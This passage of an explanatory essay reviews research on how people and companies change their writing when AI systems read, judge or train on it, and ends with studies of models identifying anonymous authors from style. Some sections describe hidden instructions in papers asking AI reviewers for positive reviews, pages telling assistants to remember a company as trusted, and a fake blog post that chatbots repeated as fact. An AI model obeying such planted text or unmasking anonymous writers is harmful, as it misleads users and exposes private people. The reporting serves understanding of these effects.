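|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
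| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the students, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues could not see which other programs people had open, so they treated pasted text as a sign of outside help, including help from ChatGPT. By that measure, use of outside help was 9.7 percentage points higher among people who expected an AI judge. Pasting also explains the difference in time between the groups, which disappears when pasted and typed captions are compared separately. But the pasting was concentrated in a few people. Only 26 participants pasted text in 18 or more of the 20 rounds, and about ten extra people pasting every caption in the group that expected an AI judge would produce the gap in pasting between the groups.

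ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who had written for it, while the students gave those people slightly higher grades. Almog and colleagues trace this disagreement to length. Both preferred longer captions, but an extra 100 characters added about one point to the students' grades and only half a point to ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, which should have added about 0.22 points to their grades from the students. They scored only 0.10 points higher, so at a given length their captions were about 0.12 points worse. The same calculation with ChatGPT's grades makes them about 0.38 points worse. Across several ways of grading, Almog and colleagues estimate that quality at a given length fell by between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation.

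Controlling for length in this way is risky because the announced evaluator also changed the length. Suppose half the writers are careful and always earn a grade of 6, while the other half are casual and always earn a 5. Careful writers produce 250 characters for a human judge and casual writers produce 210. For ChatGPT, everyone adds 40 characters of padding, which brings the lengths to 290 and 250. Among captions of 250 characters, those written for a person then come from careful writers and earn a 6, while those written for ChatGPT come from casual writers and earn a 5. The captions for ChatGPT look a point worse, even though each writer earns the same grade with either judge.

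The uncorrected grades avoid this problem, but they point in opposite directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people wrote longer captions and pasted more text when writing for ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that their captions were worse.

Participants also seem to have misjudged their readers. The student judges rewarded length more than ChatGPT did, but Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept captions short for a human judge because they expected a human to like concise writing.

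People may have used outside tools less for a human judge because they expected a human to disapprove more than an AI would. Some evidence supports that expectation. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied applications for teaching fellowships in Ghana, where about 60% of applicants relied on text from a language model. Human screeners at first gave these essays significantly higher scores, but that advantage halved as they read more applications and learned to recognise AI writing. GPT-4 graded the same essays and did not become stricter. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found that a US master's programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than comparable applicants without them. AI judges may even prefer some AI-written text, as *AI evaluators favor job applications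 written by certain AI models* (2026) found. Announcing that an AI will judge a text can therefore lead people to use more AI assistance, which may change the text in ways they never planned.

Almog and colleagues point out that some workers caption images to produce training data for AI. If an AI judged that work, the audience effect would enter the data even if nobody published the text. Using an AI judge would be tempting because it is much cheaper. Grading every caption in the experiment cost $11.67 with ChatGPT, not counting a day spent writing the program, and $6,480 with the students.

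### A warning about AI detection

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available to help. Twelve of them saw a notice saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine saw no notice. The score had no consequences for anyone, so the stakes were much lower than they would be if a teacher or employer used the detector.

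Tabach then showed 251 online judges pairs of texts that argued the same side, one from each group, and asked which text a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had a chatbot available. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges picked the warned writer 54.13% of the time. If every comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least that far from 50% would occur about once in 4,000 experiments.

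However, the comparisons are not independent, because they involve only 41 texts, each appearing about 98 times. A text with a lively opening will win repeatedly, and each win is mostly further evidence about that opening. Adding judges makes us surer which of these texts seem human, but it can't make up for having only twelve warned writers and nine unwarned ones.

Success rates for individual texts ranged from 29.8% to 76.5%. If all 41 texts had seemed equally human, about 39 would be expected to fall between 40% and 60%, but at least twelve fell outside that range. The writer also mattered, as three people each had both of their texts among the ten most successful, and one of them had received no warning. Tabach acknowledges that the results cluster in this way and plans an analysis that accounts for it.

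One warned writer, P26, never messaged the chatbot, and judges picked this writer's two texts as human 76.5% and 72.4% of the time. Without those two texts, the warned group's share falls to 52.11% of 1,821 comparisons. Even if we treat those comparisons as independent, chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time. P26 may still belong in the analysis, because the warning may be why this person avoided the chatbot. Tabach reports that several warned writers gave up the chatbot and no unwarned writer did. But some people never use chatbots for writing, and with twelve warned writers, one such person can produce much of the result.

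Tabach also scored each submission from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched any one of the chatbot's replies. The medians were 0.978 for unwarned writers and 0.953 for warned ones, so most people in both groups pasted a reply almost word for word. Vocabulary, sentence length, first-person words and contractions also looked similar in the two groups. The sample was too small for Tabach to run statistical tests on these features, so a real difference is still possible. The judges may have noticed something the measurements missed, or they may have been reacting to a few distinctive writers who were in the warned group by chance.

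Detection software can change behaviour when people know what it detects and expect a penalty. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software and penalties. Those students knew they had to stop copying, whereas the notice in Tabach's experiment did not explain to writers what AI-sounding text is.

### Conflicting results

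Not every experiment has found a difference. Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Undergraduates’ Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader*, gave 110 undergraduates a short writing test based on an essay from the ACT, a US college entrance exam. Coders compared the essays' ideas, development, organisation and language, and the study found no difference in writing style between essays for a supposed human grader and those for a supposed AI grader. With only 110 participants, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the ones Goergen and colleagues found with real stakes. Still, the students did the kind of free writing they do at school, which is closer to ordinary prose than a ranking of eight attributes.

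An older experiment found a change in the opposite direction from the captions. For *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020), 124 people, mostly German students, recorded spoken answers to interview questions. Those who expected automatic evaluation gave shorter answers, reported less deceptive self-presentation and felt they had fewer chances to perform. The experiment predates ChatGPT and used speech rather than typed captions. Perhaps people in 2020 thought charm would not help them with a program, while people in 2024 thought detail would help them with ChatGPT, but neither experiment measured those beliefs. If this explanation is right, the way people write for AI will change as their ideas about it change.

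Some people avoid being judged by an AI. In *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) found that fewer people applied for a competitive position when a language model took part in the evaluation, and that the drop was larger among women. Less competitive women applied least often, although they received the strongest evaluations of any group when the AI judged alone. Their mistaken expectations of the AI kept them from applying. An experiment that assigns everyone a writing task can't detect this avoidance.

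### Does a shared belief make writing more alike?

Goergen and colleagues think people might write differently when an AI will judge the result. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), an article about their research, described candidates as presenting a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". De Bellis made a stronger claim in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable."

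The experiments do not establish homogenization, because an average can move without people becoming more alike. Suppose two applicants would normally rate themselves 4 and 6 on the analytical scale. If each adds half a point for the AI, they end up at 4.5 and 6.5, still two points apart. If each instead moves a quarter of the way towards the maximum of 7, they end up at 4.75 and 6.25, only 1.5 points apart. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the applicants become more alike only in the second.

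More generally, let *x* be what a person would write with no judge in mind, *T* the target they think the judge prefers, and *w* how far they move towards it, from 0 for not at all to 1 for all the way. What they produce is

*y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wT*

If everyone has the same target *T* and gives it the same weight *w*, the standard deviation shrinks to 1 − *w* times its original size. If people disagree about *T*, their texts converge less, and with enough disagreement the texts can become more varied than before. Moving in the same direction is therefore not enough to make texts more alike, because people must also aim at roughly the same point.

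To tell whether people's writing only shifted or also became more alike, researchers have to compare the spread of results as well as the averages. Goergen and colleagues tested means and medians. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether the answers for an AI were also closer together, although scores on a scale that stops at 7 bunch together when many of them are near the top. Almog and colleagues plotted the full range of caption lengths and found that captions for ChatGPT were longer throughout. This shows a shift in length, but they did not measure whether the captions became more similar in content.

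Tabach is the only one of the three to describe differences in how individual writers responded to the machine, and those differences seem to have grown among the warned writers. Some of them gave up the chatbot, while others had long exchanges with it. Warned writers averaged 8,717 tokens per session and unwarned writers 5,411, but the warned group's median was slightly lower, so a few heavy users account for its higher average. With so few writers, this only describes the people in the study. Tabach also measured variation in sentence length, but that covers variety within one text and doesn't show whether the essays resembled one another.

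The kind of reward should matter too. A pass mark gives everyone a reason to do just enough to pass, while a prize for the top 30%, like the one for the captions, gives people some reason to stand out. An AI judge can also reward originality directly. Karwowski's *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* reports two experiments, one with 554 people and one with 36,198 at a museum exhibit, in which participants solved problems or made sketches while an AI scored their ideas. The feedback made their work more original on average. Participants could see the scores, so they did not have to guess what the AI would score highly.

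The EU's AI Act will require some disclosure of what an AI judge looks for in high-risk uses such as hiring. Applicants who now guess differently about the criteria would all write to the actual ones, which could make their applications more alike if the criteria are narrow. Broad criteria might have the opposite effect. When Goergen and colleagues told people that an algorithm might value intuition, the median answer moved away from analysis, but they did not test whether individual answers moved further apart.

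## How has writing changed where machines already read it?

Companies wrote for machine readers long before ChatGPT. Every company listed in the United States files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and investment funds use software to analyse these reports. The companies have more at stake than the participants in the laboratory experiments, because the software's analysis can trigger trades in their shares. When Luke Ellis ran the investment company Man Group, he took coaching to avoid words and phrases that such software might pick up.

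*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether companies in general adapt their reports for software. It covers the first two links of the chain and partly covers the third, since the reports are public and a crawler can collect them.

### Counting the machine readers

The SEC used to publish logs of who downloaded each filing from its website. In their June 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. They also counted the web crawlers that the logs identified. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

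The measure for each new filing is the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, so it reflects how much machine reading managers could have expected when they wrote. One standard deviation in this measure corresponds to roughly a sixfold difference in downloads.

Machine downloads are only a rough measure of machine readership. In the measure's favor, half of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were hedge funds known for trading by computer, such as Renaissance Technologies. But the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million machine downloads from 2004 to 2016, so most of the traffic must have come from elsewhere. Some may have come from data vendors or academics who never traded on what they collected.

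Cao and colleagues first looked at formatting. They scored each filing on how easily a program could separate tables from text, extract numbers and identify the parts of a table, on whether the filing was complete without external exhibits, and on how many of its characters were standard. A sixfold increase in machine downloads was associated with a score 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by people had no clear relation to the score, as we would expect if companies were formatting for software. Tidier tables hardly affect what a language model learns about the world, but changes in wording could matter more.

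### A list of words to avoid

Software can judge a report's tone simply by counting its negative words. Researchers and investors long used a general-purpose list from Harvard, but almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, and it became the leading list for software that scores the tone of these documents.

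Cao and colleagues used this publication as an event. They compared about 158,500 reports from before and after 2011, leaving out that year, with an equation whose main terms are:

listed words per 100 = *b*₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + *b*₂ × machine downloads + company characteristics + year + error

Machine downloads are measured on a log scale, and "after 2011" equals 1 for later reports and 0 for earlier ones. A negative *b*₁ means that companies with more machine readers reduced their use of the listed words more after the list was published.

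The estimate of *b*₁ was −0.050 in comparisons of each company with itself over time and −0.062 in comparisons of companies within an industry. At those estimates, a company with six times as many machine downloads would use 9 to 11 fewer listed words in a 10,000-word report, a reduction of 5% to 7% from the average of about 163.

The frequency of words on the Harvard list rose by about 2 or 5 per 10,000, depending on the comparison, and only the larger rise was statistically significant. Managers may have replaced some words on the new list with negative words that appeared only on the Harvard list.

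This contrast helps separate an audience effect from a change in business conditions. A company has less bad news to report in a better year, so we might expect it to use fewer negative words of every kind. If it is editing for software, it has a reason to cut only the words the software counts, and only after it can find out which ones they are. Until 2011, the gap between the two word counts followed the same trend in the most and least downloaded thirds of filings. After that, the most downloaded third used relatively fewer words from the new list.

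The effect was also about a third larger among companies that had more to gain because they were about to raise unusually large amounts of outside money, although that difference is statistically weak. It was 40% smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where playing down bad news is more dangerous.

### Other explanations for the missing words

The Harvard list is an imperfect comparison because most of its negative words are neutral in finance, so a word like "liability" may appear as often in a good year as in a bad one. Across all filings, the words that declined most after 2011 included "restatement", "misstatement", "closure" and "restructuring". Such events become rarer as an economy recovers, and after 2011 the economy was recovering from the financial crisis. If heavily downloaded companies recovered faster, the same pattern could appear without anyone editing for a machine.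 The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. Those controls cover the most obvious events but not every closure or late payment.

The date is also less precise than it seems, because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009. Anyone could read it, including human analysts and the consultants who help companies write reports. Some managers may have dropped a word because they learned from the research that investors dislike it, whether a person or a machine reads the report. The link with machine downloads makes this less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule it out.

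A word count also cannot show whether a company left out a problem or described it in milder terms. A model trained on the reports would miss information in the first case and learn different vocabulary in the second.

Cao and colleagues ran another test using the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that takes account of word order and context, so changing a single word is less likely to change how it labels a sentence. They used a version trained on financial text to label each sentence in the section where managers discuss their results. Because the download logs ended in 2017, they measured machine readership by the share of a company's stock that belonged to investment firms advertising AI jobs. After BERT's release, companies with more of this ownership reduced their negative sentences by more. The coefficient implies a reduction of about 0.4 percentage points for every ten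 percentage points of ownership.

This suggests that the 2011 result was not a one-off, but it is weaker evidence because the later period is a single year, 2019, and there is no second measure of tone, like the Harvard list, to show how business conditions alone would have changed tone.

### Filings in the age of chatbots

Companies know that any investor can ask ChatGPT to summarize a filing. DFIN, which helps companies prepare filings, now publishes advice called *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026). But there is no published list of words to avoid when writing for language models, so companies have to guess or experiment.

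According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students try to make a model's reading more favourable by moving paragraphs without rewriting them. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise shows that companies could use this method, but not how many do.

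Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the wording of 108 management discussions from 27 large US companies. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on executives' legal liability, her early study found that positive language increased from 2021 to 2024 even when results got worse, while words such as "might" and "could" became rarer. Companies with many machine readers had also hedged less after 2011, using fewer words from Loughran and McDonald's lists of uncertain and weakly committed terms.

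In a second study, which she describes in *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Bar-Hava asked ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how well 80 such discussions from 20 companies suited machine readers. The scores rose steadily over the same four years. However, discussions scored higher for an impersonal tone, consistency and structured formatting, which could also come from drafting with a chatbot. She had no comparison group of companies with few machine readers, so her studies are much weaker evidence of an audience effect than the one by Cao and colleagues. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language is more positive than the rest, which would produce the same trend even if companies weren't thinking about machine readers.

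Some companies seem to have responded by saying less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines managers' voluntary forecasts. Investors usually suspect that a silent company has bad news. Silence becomes more attractive if investors' AI tools sometimes invent forecasts, because investors can then mistake a silent company for one that made a respectable forecast, and because they trust real forecasts a little less.

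To test this, the study compared companies whose analysts had technical skills, and so were more likely to use AI, with companies whose analysts lacked those skills. The two groups followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Afterwards, the companies with technical analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their decline relative to the other group equalled 19.8% of the average rate. The decline was larger among companies with foreign operations. The study predicted this because these companies give a model more unrelated material to mix up.

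AI may also have made business harder to predict for exactly the companies that technical analysts follow, and managers make fewer forecasts when they are uncertain. If the study's explanation is right, though, the companies in it keep quiet because an unreliable reader has made silence less harmful to them, not because they fear punishment, as the social media users in Hong Kong did.

### Job applications and research papers

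Evidence from real job applications is weaker. The Upwork freelancers only rated themselves on a scale. The applications in Ghana and to the US master's programme do contain prose, but applicants who used a chatbot may have wanted to save time or improve their English rather than please a screening program. Employers also keep applications private, so even a large change in cover letters would mostly stay out of a training corpus unless applicants carried the same habits into public profiles.

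People who write research papers have good reason to suspect that reviewers will use AI. By early 2024, researchers had found words typical of ChatGPT spreading through the peer reviews of AI conferences. Some authors responded by hiding requests for a positive review in their papers, in white text or tiny type that a person would overlook but a program would read. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand the job to an AI.

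Seventeen papers is a small number for a site that received 24,226 in October 2024 alone, although a search for known phrases would miss cleverer attempts. These authors did not need to change their visible prose, because they had added separate text for the machine. Software that collects training text would also extract the hidden sentence unless a filter removed it. It is harder to tell whether authors change their visible arguments to suit an AI reviewer, because many already use AI to translate or polish their papers, which also changes the wording.

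### Web pages that chatbots might quote

Writing aimed at AI systems can quickly change their answers. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon presented him as the world's best hot-dog-eating technology journalist, according to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026). Some companies also hide instructions that tell an AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These cases show why someone might write for a chatbot, but not how much ordinary web writing has changed.

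In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for such a change in over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. Etsy gets many of its visitors from ChatGPT, and its sellers were already debating in online forums how to adapt to AI, according to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*.

Frey and Ethayarajh asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, whether it would select a listing or pass. They then trained another model to predict the answer, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement shows how much usable information the text contains about the AI's decision:

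usable information = log₂(probability of the actual decision, with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

Half the decisions in the balanced sample were "select", so a prediction made without the text would be right half the time. A text that made the decision certain would add 1 bit of information. Listings from before ChatGPT's release contained 0.645 bits on average, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more. Roughly speaking, the text raised the probability assigned to the correct decision from 50% to 78% in the older listings and to 86% in the newer ones. People who judged the same kinds of listings showed no such gain.

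The timing fits an audience effect fairly well. Usable information jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then fell back. It rose again after October 2024, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search, which could read live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers adapted too early, saw no reward and tried again when a machine could find them.

They also tested whether AI-assisted writing could explain the result. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase listings from before ChatGPT raised usable information by only 0.019 bits. A commercial detector classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period.

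A decision can be easier to predict without being more favourable, as when a listing includes the word "junk". All the listings also come from a copy of the site made in November 2025, so the older ones are only those that sellers had kept up for at least three years. These may never have been typical. The rephrasing test kept the facts the same, so it can't rule out that sellers asked a chatbot which features to mention. Listings now suit AI readers better, but the data don't establish whether sellers intended this.

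### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Writers can suffer when their work looks AI-generated, as the applicants to the US master's programme found. By early 2024, researchers had publicly named several words that ChatGPT overused, including "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked these words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often in April 2024, within weeks of the publicity. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had named in a less noticed paper, continued to become more common.

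A different explanation is that newer models use these words less. Another group attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta point out that the decline began earlier. Authors could also have avoided these words while still using AI. When Geng and Trotta told a model to revise abstracts without four of the suspicious words, it used them less often but still used them sometimes.

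*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) extends the record to 2025 with the full texts of 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Of the 80 terms tracked, 30 became less common in 2025. The table gives the share of articles that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
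| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| innovative | 9.6% | 12.6% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Early lists of suspicious words included "pivotal", "innovative", "intricate" and "showcasing", but only "intricate" and "showcasing" declined. Those two were rare before ChatGPT, so they stand out, whereas an author can use "innovative" without arousing suspicion. Geng and Trotta give the same explanation for "significant". It doesn't explain "underscores", which was as rare as "delve" in 2021 and is still spreading, perhaps because it never became as notorious.

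The split between "delve" and "underscore" also suggests that authors kept using AI. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 59.3% of the biomedical papers containing "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", compared with 1.3% in 2022. If authors had stopped using the tools that produced both words, both should have declined. More likely, authors deleted "delve", told the model to avoid it or switched to a model that used it less. Several new models had come out by 2025, so the timing argument that works for April 2024 doesn't show which of these happened.

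Readers have since become suspicious of sentence patterns as well as words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is about the rise of antithesis, the pairing of opposites, in papers on language technology. Many readers also treat the em dash as a sign of AI, but these word counts can't show whether writers have begun to avoid it.

### When do writers converge?

Writers converge most easily when they share a target, and the 2011 word list gave every company that wanted a good score from the software the same words to remove. Companies with few machine readers had less reason to remove them, so their tone diverged from that of companies with many. Reports from companies with many machine readers may also have become more alike, but Cao and colleagues did not measure similarity between reports. When companies don't know which wording a machine will rate highly,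 as with language models, they may reorder paragraphs, sound more cheerful or stop issuing forecasts, and those responses need not make their texts alike.

Human readers can counteract the pressure to write for machines. On Etsy, listings for electronics changed more than average, while listings for art, collectibles, books and music showed no detectable change. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that buyers in these categories tend to dislike signs of AI. A job applicant may face both pressures if the application goes first to a program that favours AI-written prose and then to a recruiter who has learned to recognise it.

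Writers can only avoid the signs of AI that they know about. The use of "delve" in papers fell more than halfway back to its level before ChatGPT, but in the same year "enhance" reached nearly two thirds of articles. Authors who try not to sound like an AI may therefore restore some variety by avoiding a few notorious words, while their papers grow more alike in their use of common ones.

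## Who writes for future models on purpose, and who stops writing?

Companies and online sellers adapt to machine readers that can soon reward them or cost them money. Writers get nothing back from model training, but a few now write for it deliberately because they expect the resulting models to talk to far more people than will ever read their work. Others have reacted to the same prospect by locking, deleting or withholding what they make.

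### The case for writing to models

The best-known advocates of writing for future models are Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI for years, and the economist Tyler Cowen. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stay silent leave future models without their knowledge, their preferences or any trace of who they were.

One reason to write for models is to teach them facts. Gwern publishes his code with long explanations so that models will get better at the kind of work he wants from them, and he would even pay to have his website in training corpora. In a newspaper column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) reported that he already used language models at least ten times as much as Google. If others do the same, a writer who corrects what a model has learned about a topic reaches everyone who asks it about that topic.

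Both men also hope to pass on their opinions. Gwern's argument depends on timing, since a view that enters the corpus now might be copied into synthetic text and carried into later models. In an interview quoted in Dan Kagan-Kans's American Scholar article *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, he compared writing to voting on what AI will become.

One argument for writing for future models is that writers might in some sense survive death. Gwern expects future AI to reconstruct people's personalities from their writing, and suggests that people write as the person they would like to become. Cowen makes the milder claim that a model could tell someone's great-grandchildren what that person thought. For writers who want this, he advises covering many subjects and describing what upsets them and what they treasure.

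Cowen also suggests being nice to AIs. Scholars tend to cite people who cite them, and a model that has learned from human writing may also have learned to return favours, though he calls this conjecture. Kagan-Kans, reporting the idea, imagined every new article opening with a short plea to a "most wise GPT".

A few people say openly that they write for future models. Kagan-Kans found that not many writers were doing so yet. He noticed himself working with more urgency and sometimes choosing themes that would last longer, but he had also just become a father and couldn't tell whether fatherhood or the thought of AI readers was the cause.

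### How much can one writer change?

The blogger Scott Alexander goes through the case for writing for AIs point by point in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He accepts that teaching them facts works for now, since ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts when he asks it a question. But he expects that within a few years models will review the evidence on a topic as well as he can and won't need his summary.

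That objection applies to summaries of published evidence. However well a model reasons, it can't work out what happened at a particular meeting, or what an illness felt like to one patient, if nobody recorded it. First-hand accounts should therefore stay valuable longer than reviews of other people's research.

Alexander considers whether a good essay in favour of atheism could influence a model's opinions. His first objection is that post-training will override it. He argues that companies will train their models to be neutral on religion because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the corpus. This is plausible for religion, but developers have less reason to control a model's opinions on, say, office meetings.

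His second objection is that even if a model did take its opinions from the corpus, one essay would be too small a part of it to matter. Even a 100,000-word book, at roughly 130,000 tokens, is only about one part in 170 million of a 22-trillion-token corpus like that of *K2-Horizon*. But the whole corpus is the right comparison only for a subject that people have argued about widely for centuries. If only a few hundred pages discuss a subject, one more good page could matter, especially if other people go on to discuss it.

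Alexander's third objection is that a superintelligent AI could reason about religion for itself, far beyond anything his essay could add. The essay would matter only to an AI that does more than average its training data but can't yet outthink the author, and he doubts that anyone has a theory of AI motivation that predicts this. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told Kagan-Kans that the human influence left in such a future felt "rather uninspiring".

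The third objection is stronger for factual disputes than for values, because reasoning has to start from some idea of what matters. Gwern could reply that the corpus supplies that starting point. Alexander considers a version of this reply and is not persuaded. He argues that an AI that cared enough to consult people's values would already have the most basic ones, such as fairness, and he doesn't want to impose his other preferences on his descendants. If the AI wanted people's votes on open moral questions, he thinks a short list of opinions would be more useful than a whole career of writing.

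He has no practical objection to being simulated, but the idea gives him "the creeps". He also points out that many people share a style and a set of opinions but are still different individuals, so a convincing imitation might not be the same person.

Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, offers a narrower defence in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He agrees with Alexander that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, but he wants models to pass his ideas on to human readers. His example is "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Far more people know the term than know her original talk, because others kept discussing it. That discussion also gave the idea a much larger share of the training data than the talk alone could have, and GPT-5 used the term as soon as someone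 asked about coordination work.

This defence avoids most of Alexander's objections. It doesn't depend on influencing an AI's values, and companies have little reason to train a model out of using a harmless phrase. But it applies only to people who write to spread ideas. Goedecke says that writing for AI is counterproductive for anyone who writes to make money, since readers may get a reasonable copy from ChatGPT for free.

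Goedecke rejects Cowen's advice to be nice, arguing that praising AI in a post is as useless as praising Google to improve a page's search ranking. Pretraining has no step for rewarding authors. But flattery could conceivably affect what an answering system quotes, since such a system works from the page itself. Neither Cowen nor Goedecke tested this.

The practical advice is to publish more, without a paywall, on pages that a crawler can easily read. Goedecke says he wrote so much that year partly to get an early place in the training data, but he advises against changing one's style because nobody knows which style would work. Kagan-Kans reports that public relations advisers, who mostly want chatbots to quote their clients, recommend clear structure and plenty of headings. Writing for training data may therefore increase the amount of text without making it more uniform, while writing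 to be quoted by chatbots gives people a common format to copy.

### How models recognise an author

Writing more in public also makes a person easier to identify. Many texts in a corpus appear next to their author's name or username, so a model learns which names go with which subjects and turns of phrase. If someone later pastes in an unsigned passage and asks who wrote it, the model may be able to name the author without searching the web.

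In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether AI could identify her from unpublished drafts, and described the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, named her from 125 words about a Ukrainian television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. With a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words to identify her. To check that Claude wasn't using her account details, she repeated tests through Anthropic's API and had a friend run them on his computer.

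The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, got similar results with two paragraphs from unpublished posts and an email about the fans in a dance hall. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all named him every time. The columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026).

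The same tests also produced failures. None of the three models recognised Kaufman in four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, each 332 to 602 words long. Claude also failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their real names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it instead named two other members, both close friends of hers. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. But Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities and reports that Claude reliably identified him too.

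These are informal tests by people who knew the answer and chose the passages. The passages also contained clues besides style. For example, few people write to a dance organisation about its ventilation. A much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026), gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. It used 18,677 texts that had never been public or that had appeared after the models' training data ended.

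The largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The table shows how its results on newly published text varied with how much a person had written or how well known they were.

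| Author | Texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction writer with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% |
| Fiction writer with 1,000 to 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

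The subject also mattered. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a Reddit forum about C++ programming, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because AI developers include more programming discussions in their training data.

Topic, as well as style, can reveal who wrote a text. In a separate test on 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 was asked to suggest people who worked on each paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, it named one 76% of the time. A person who hides their style but keeps writing about an unusual specialty may still be recognisable.

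The results complicate Alexander's second objection. One person's Reddit comments are a tiny part of any corpus, yet the model learned enough from them to recognise new ones, though recognising a writer doesn't mean adopting their opinions. The results also give some support to a modest version of Gwern's idea about simulation. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments imitating that user. For 45% of the accounts it knew best, it later attributed at least one of the two imitations to the intended user. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, this doesn't show that they would fool people, let alone that a model could recreate someone's mind.

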